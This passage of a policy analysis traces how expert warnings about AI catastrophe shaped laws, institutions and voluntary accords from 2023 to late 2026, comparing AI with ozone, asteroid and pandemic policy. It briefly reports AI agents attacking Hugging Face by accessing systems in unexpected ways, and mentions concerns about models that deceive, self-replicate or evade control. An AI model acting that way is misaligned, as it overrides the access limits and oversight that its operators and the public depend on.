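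Governments were slower about asteroids, but spent so little that few people objected. Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and by the early 1990s most experts accepted that impacts still threatened people. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA, encouraged by Congress, committed to finding 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within a decade, and it finished only slightly late. The search cost about $4 million a year for much of that time. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. But Congress had also told NASA in 2005 to find 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and provided too little money. By then NASA had found fewer than half.

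Governments have done much worse on climate change. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Governments signed a treaty in 1992, but it contained no binding cuts. By 1995 the UN's climate panel had concluded that humans were having a discernible influence on the climate. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries such as China. Global emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 percent higher in 2024 than in 1990. Clean energy began to spread quickly only after the price of solar power fell by nearly 90 percent in the 2010s.

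Pandemics are the most worrying comparison because warnings, broad expert agreement and international rules were all in place before 2020. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine warned about new infections in 1992, and few experts disagreed after that. SARS killed almost 800 people in 2002–2003, and governments strengthened the World Health Organization's rules in 2005. Better preparation would have cost about one or two dollars per person per year, but interest faded after each outbreak. In September 2019 an international monitoring board warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions and that the world was not ready. The following month, countries scored an average of 40 out of 100 on an index of preparedness.

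### Testing AI against the same conditions

| Danger | Cheap remedy | Few losers | Visible event | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Yes, once companies expected rules | Yes | Antarctic hole, 1985 | National agencies and a UN programme |
| Asteroid impact | Yes | Almost none | Comet hits Jupiter, 1994 | NASA |
| Pandemics before 2020 | Yes, but needed every year | Few | Several, soon forgotten | Yes, with weak powers |
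| Climate change | Not until the 2010s | No | Mostly gradual | UN bodies that cannot compel |
| AI catastrophe | Unknown | No | Agents attack Hugging Face, 2026 | None with clear authority |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and they were chosen with their outcomes already known. Still, governments acted faster when the remedy cost little and hurt few people. A visible event and a responsible body helped, but they were not enough in the case of pandemics. NASA could nearly finish finding large asteroids, while pandemic preparation has to continue through decades without a pandemic, and politicians can cut it in each year's budget. AI safeguards would probably also need continued upkeep and face the same yearly risk of cuts.

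The cost of making AI safe is unknown because nobody agrees on what would work. Outside testing is cheap compared with what companies spend on training, but it only finds problems. A long pause could cause large losses by delaying any medicines and economic growth that AI might bring. It would also hurt powerful groups, including investors, chip makers and any government that thinks it is ahead.

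The attack on Hugging Face was visible but did little damage, and experts disagree about what it means. The Antarctic ozone hole had not hurt anyone either when scientists found it, but satellite images made it easy to understand. A swarm of agents inside a company's computers is harder to show in a picture.

Americans disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Congress had passed no AI regulation by early October 2026, 商傳媒 reports, and the safety principles companies had voluntarily accepted specified no consequences for breaking them.

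Only a few companies make the most dangerous AI systems, as was true of CFCs, so regulators would have to watch a handful of laboratories and chip makers rather than every farm and power station. Some of those companies have also asked for common rules, as DuPont did once it feared that the United States might restrict CFCs while foreign competitors kept selling them. But DuPont could expect to sell a substitute, and no AI company yet has a version of superintelligence that it can show to be safe.

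## When has elite concern changed policy?

Elite warnings about AI catastrophe have helped to create institutions within months, but binding law has come slowly and mostly from outside the US federal government. The clearest success was in Britain in 2023, when the prime minister quoted the extinction statement in the speech that announced an AI safety institute. In the United States, a federal reporting requirement introduced in autumn 2023 lasted less than 15 months. By early December 2026, the much louder alarm of that September had led six companies to make promises with set dates, but had not led to a federal law.

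### Telling influence from coincidence

A warning can't have caused a decision that officials had already made, but a policy that follows a warning may still have had other causes. Official documents that cite the warning are better evidence of influence than timing, though officials also cite experts to justify what they already wanted to do. Decision-makers' own accounts also help, though politicians would rather say they listened to scientists than to donors. The hardest test is whether an accident, public opinion, pressure from companies or some other cause would have produced the same policy without the warning.

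Policies also differ in how binding they are. A statement commits a government to very little. An institution has staff and a budget, which a later government can cut or redirect. Companies can drop a voluntary commitment, though doing so causes some embarrassment. Breaking a binding duty carries a legal penalty, but a new president or legislature may be able to remove the duty.

### 2023: from the extinction statement to Bletchley

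British policy changed direction in ten weeks. In a white paper published on 29 March 2023, the government promised light regulation of AI and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement six days later. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety.

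In October Sunak quoted the extinction statement in the speech that announced the AI Safety Institute. He added that people need not lose sleep over the risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen. The quotation is unusually direct evidence of influence, though the executives' visit may have influenced him more than the statement did, since they had made their case in person first.

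Sunak had other reasons to act. In April, before either event, his government had set aside £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, partly to build up British industry. He also wanted a role for Britain outside the EU, and said in June that the UK should be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. These motives explain why he wanted to do something about AI, but not why he chose safety. The taskforce is an example of what the warnings changed. Its first chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just called for slowing the race to "God-like AI", and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

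The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed an expert review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Sunak did not propose a law, because he thought it was too early to regulate something nobody fully understood. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and in May 2026 campaigners were still asking it to keep that promise.

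President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is a weaker case of influence. It required companies training models above a certain size to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of such models included those that could evade human control through deception, so the drafters knew about the concern over loss of control. But the order did not mention extinction, and most of it dealt with fraud, discrimination, jobs and national security. Biden's staff had been working on several of those subjects since before ChatGPT was released. Bruce Reed, one of his deputy chiefs of staff, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had also added to Biden's worries about the technology.

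Congress produced less. In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of private forums, including one on doomsday scenarios. His group of two Democrats and two Republicans then recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it (Jalonick 2024). Schumer said he and the House speaker had agreed to pass AI legislation before the end of 2024, but Senate Republicans walked away after that year's elections (Axios 2024). One of the bills that died would have authorised the new US AI Safety Institute to develop standards. Its sponsor, Senator Maria Cantwell, said it and several others "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the session between an election and the new Congress (IAPP).

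| Measure from 2023 | Type | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Statement | Nobody withdrew it, but later summits turned to other subjects |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Institution | Renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025; still testing models in December 2026 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Institution | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with less emphasis on safety |
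| Safety promises by seven US companies, July | Voluntary commitment | No law replaced them, and nobody could enforce them |
| Reporting duty in Biden's order | Binding duty | Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after less than 15 months |

The only binding duty in the table was the first to be revoked. Biden had created it by executive order under the Defense Production Act, so his successor could revoke it by signing another order. The institutes lasted longer, perhaps because governments with quite different views on extinction risk still wanted someone to test whether a model could help hackers and terrorists.

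### 2024–2025: warnings continue, policy turns

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Nine days later, Bengio and almost a hundred other experts published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which covered loss of control among other risks. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which contained little about catastrophic risk.

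Expert concern had not faded between the Bletchley and Paris summits, so a loss of concern can't explain the change in policy. The simplest explanation for the change in Washington is the 2024 election, since the Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek also released a cheap and capable model three weeks before the Paris summit, which strengthened the argument for racing to develop AI. Expert concern may have been necessary for the policies of 2023, but it was not enough to keep them.

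Later summits continued this trend. In February 2026, 86 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). MeriTalk contrasts the declaration's emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures" with Bletchley's focus on safety. At the New Delhi summit, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams).

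#### California says no, then yes

California's SB 1047 would have been the first US law aimed directly at AI catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm co-sponsored it. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did LeCun, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

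The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not rest on an empirical study of where AI was heading. Companies had lobbied him hard, and nobody outside his office can say how far his stated reasons were the real ones.

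Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to recommend a better approach than the bill he had vetoed. In June 2025 they reported that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown since their draft that March, and they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on those ideas and cited the report in its text. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

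This sequence is the best evidence that expert opinion has shaped a binding law on catastrophic AI risk in the United States. But the experts helped by making the demands milder. SB 53 does not require a shutdown switch or forbid the release of a dangerous model. It also drew on promises companies had already made. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 made publication compulsory for the largest developers.

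New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under pressure from the industry, Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought the bill close to SB 53. She signed it that December, days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

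| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Models presumed to pose "systemic risk", mainly by the computing power used to train them | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | The most capable models, from companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
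| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Similar, with 72 hours to report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | January 2027 |

#### Europe's slower route

The warnings of 2023 partly influenced the EU's duties, but the work had begun earlier. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules based on a system's intended use and little about general-purpose models. Governments were already discussing how to include these models in 2022, before ChatGPT made the gap obvious. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act responded to the pause letter, saying they found parts of it alarmist but agreed with its core message. They promised rules for very powerful AI.

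That is a decision-maker's own account, and the text of the Act supports it. An explanatory passage in its introduction lists problems of control, misalignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves among the risks of the largest models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral. The rules survived, and the duties have now applied for 16 months, longer than Biden's lasted. The Commission's power to fine companies was due to start only in August 2026.

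#### A temporary pause on the states

In mid-2025 Congress came close to blocking the state laws, most of which had not yet passed. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that in one week in June, members of the House committee on China asked better-informed questions about AGI than would have been thinkable months before, and one was working on a bill to require AGI to follow human values, while the leadership was advancing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

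Worry about superintelligence probably played only a small part in that defeat. The Republican governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders campaigned against the moratorium, and much of the opposition concerned children's safety, artists' rights and states' powers. Yet the vote protected SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so people who feared catastrophe benefited from a coalition whose members had mostly joined for other reasons.

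### Summer 2026: new capabilities

The Trump administration began to reconsider its approach to AI in the spring of 2026, before the best-known warnings of that year. By May it was considering a safety review for new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that many of the ideas under discussion came from the Biden order that Trump had revoked. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes this as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach.

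A new capability seems to have mattered more here than any statement. Tom's Hardware attributes the order to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and other increasingly powerful models. But Anthropic also told the government and the public how dangerous Mythos was, so the effect of the capability is hard to separate from that of elite warning. The order was about hacking, a danger that security officials already understood, and they could support it without believing anything about extinction.

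Companies had some success in softening Trump's AI order. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that an earlier version gave the government 90 days for its reviews, and quotes *Politico*, which called the change the industry's "latest victory". The reviews were voluntary in both versions.

### Autumn 2026: three weeks in September

On Tuesday, 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher. He warned that companies were rushing to build AI that can improve itself, and that this could end in human extinction. Unusually, colleagues still at the company publicly agreed with him. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the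 next few years".

Congress reacted within days, although the House was in recess. Solender counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who called for urgent action. Their proposals had little in common. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted an existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar said they would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, which some members disliked because it might take work from their own committees.

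The people who control the congressional timetable showed no such urgency. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and the speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use them for a narrower bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027, when they hoped to have a majority. By the middle of the month three senators had bills on AI safety, but Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. One of the bills was from Josh Hawley, a Republican, who worked with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to press for a vote (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

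#### The bill that nearly moved

The most serious attempt came from Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. People with knowledge of the talks said on 10 September that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the senators' motive, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. These people thought the bill could appear within a week.

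The senators' draft bill was much stronger than anything the federal government had tried before. It would give developers a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The government could also stop the release of unsafe models, and the bill would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

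The senators disagreed over how far the bill should go, and Trump opposed regulation. On 29 September, 19 days after the bill had seemed imminent, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that a committee could take the bill up only in the lame duck session after the election. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still waiting in committee while members made plans for the Congress that begins in January.

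This effort must have built on work that predated Coxon's resignation. In June, a bipartisan pair in the House published a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. The headline of Gold's (2026) 11 September report on the Senate negotiations, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, implied that the senators had argued over the same things before. The resignation probably made an existing negotiation more urgent for a few weeks but gave neither side a reason to concede what it had refused in the summer.

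#### From "hoax" to accord

Trump's statements are evidence that the warnings did not persuade him. Asked about extinction two days after Coxon's post, he said he was not concerned about it (BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026)). The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Fifteen days later, he signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

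Under the voluntary accord, the companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On the same occasion, Trump supported the rapid building of data centres and said he would create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

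On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027, and part of its purpose is to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). Trump's tone then softened. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails, so long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

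The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

| What each company will do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team to keep watch on its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
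| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to review its compliance | End of January 2027 |

Because the promises have dates, anyone will be able to see by February which companies have kept them. But the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a damning report two years later, and ignore it without breaking any promise. Most of these companies already had safety teams, so the first commitment may change little.

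#### Warnings or incidents?

That summer's security incidents are the main alternative to Coxon as an explanation. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, seven weeks before the resignation, and the attack gave the September warnings much of their force. Some of the official response was clearly about the attack. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's role in it and sent Altman 16 questions.

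Other documents cite the warnings. Senator Ruben Gallego told Senate leaders that Coxon's departure and Hubinger's reply had prompted his letter, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Advocacy groups cited both the incidents and the whistleblowers when they wrote to the same leaders on 16 September to ask for mandatory standards set by the government.

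The accord's wording suggests that it was a response to the attack on Hugging Face. Companies are to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House language quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and this nearly describes that attack. The wording is not specific to extinction, so a president who thinks extinction risk is a hoax can sign it. The timing, however, fits the warnings better. The attack had been public since July, but the accord came three weeks after Coxon's post and 17 days after Amodei called for slowing down.

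A reasonable guess is that the incidents determined what the accord covered and the warnings determined when it happened. The elections were a third cause, since they were five weeks away and the share of voters who put AI among their top issues was rising quickly. All three pressures came together in September, so no comparison can separate their effects. The accord was signed on the day that Cruz and Klobuchar declared their talks stuck, and no one can tell whether it helped bring a law closer or reduced the pressure for one.

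California's timing was independent of Coxon's post. Newsom signed two AI safety laws on 9 September, the day after the post, but the legislature had already passed both. One has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, with a deadline of January 2028, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. LaCasse points out that neither contains SB 1047's kill switch.

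#### Outside the United States

Foreign governments and the UN have so far responded to the alarm of 2026 with statements. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

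On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He had also called for a global system of governance in July, before Coxon's warning (Brookings, 2026), so he was continuing an earlier effort more than reacting to the events of the autumn. The deadline is new, but countries look unlikely to meet it while Washington rejects global governance. G20 members, including China and Russia, have endorsed American-backed principles that favour light regulation and advise against creating new regulators.

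### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics accept that elite alarm influences policy and object to that influence. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, typically by keeping competitors out. Sacks's complaint that Amodei's plan would favour large laboratories is a version of this argument. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, made a broader charge in reply to an Amodei post about coming AI legislation. He said that technology executives write their own rules and fund the politicians who pass them, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it".

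OpenAI's calls for regulation may partly serve its business interests. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's strictest category. When OpenAI asked for more than Trump's June 2026 order required, *The Decoder* wrote that its reasons were probably a mix of real safety concerns and business interests. Compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

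The usual reply to the complaint about fixed costs is that a law can exempt small companies. Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million. A company with revenue of $10 billion would pay 0.05 percent of it, and one with revenue of $50 million would pay 10 percent, which might put it out of business. If the law covered only companies with revenue above $500 million, as the main duties of SB 53 do, no company would pay more than 1 percent. Exemptions answer the complaint quite well, but they do less for open models, because no developer, whatever its size, can control or monitor what others do with a model it gives away.

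Most of what the industry has won has made the rules weaker, which benefits small developers as well as large ones. Capture of this kind fits the companies' behaviour better than the kind Stigler's followers usually describe, in which large companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. If the largest companies had wanted such rules, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed SB 1047, which applied only to very expensive models, but they fought it. Since then, industry pressure has helped to shorten a voluntary review from 90 days to 30 and to remove the strictest parts of the RAISE Act. When companies do ask for a federal law, they often want one that would replace the states' rules, as the Senate draft would have done.

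A company's warning may be true even if the company profits from it. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes the argument that the laboratories have good reasons for alarm but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", and that the government should therefore be able to evaluate models for itself. A government with its own testers could discover whether a company was exaggerating or hiding something.

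Under the accord, each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Companies do the same for their financial accounts, and the arrangement failed badly at the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more in 2000 from advising Enron than from checking its books. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a federal board to inspect auditors and punish bad ones. No similar board exists for AI auditors. The closest thing so far is California's register, which is not due until 2029.
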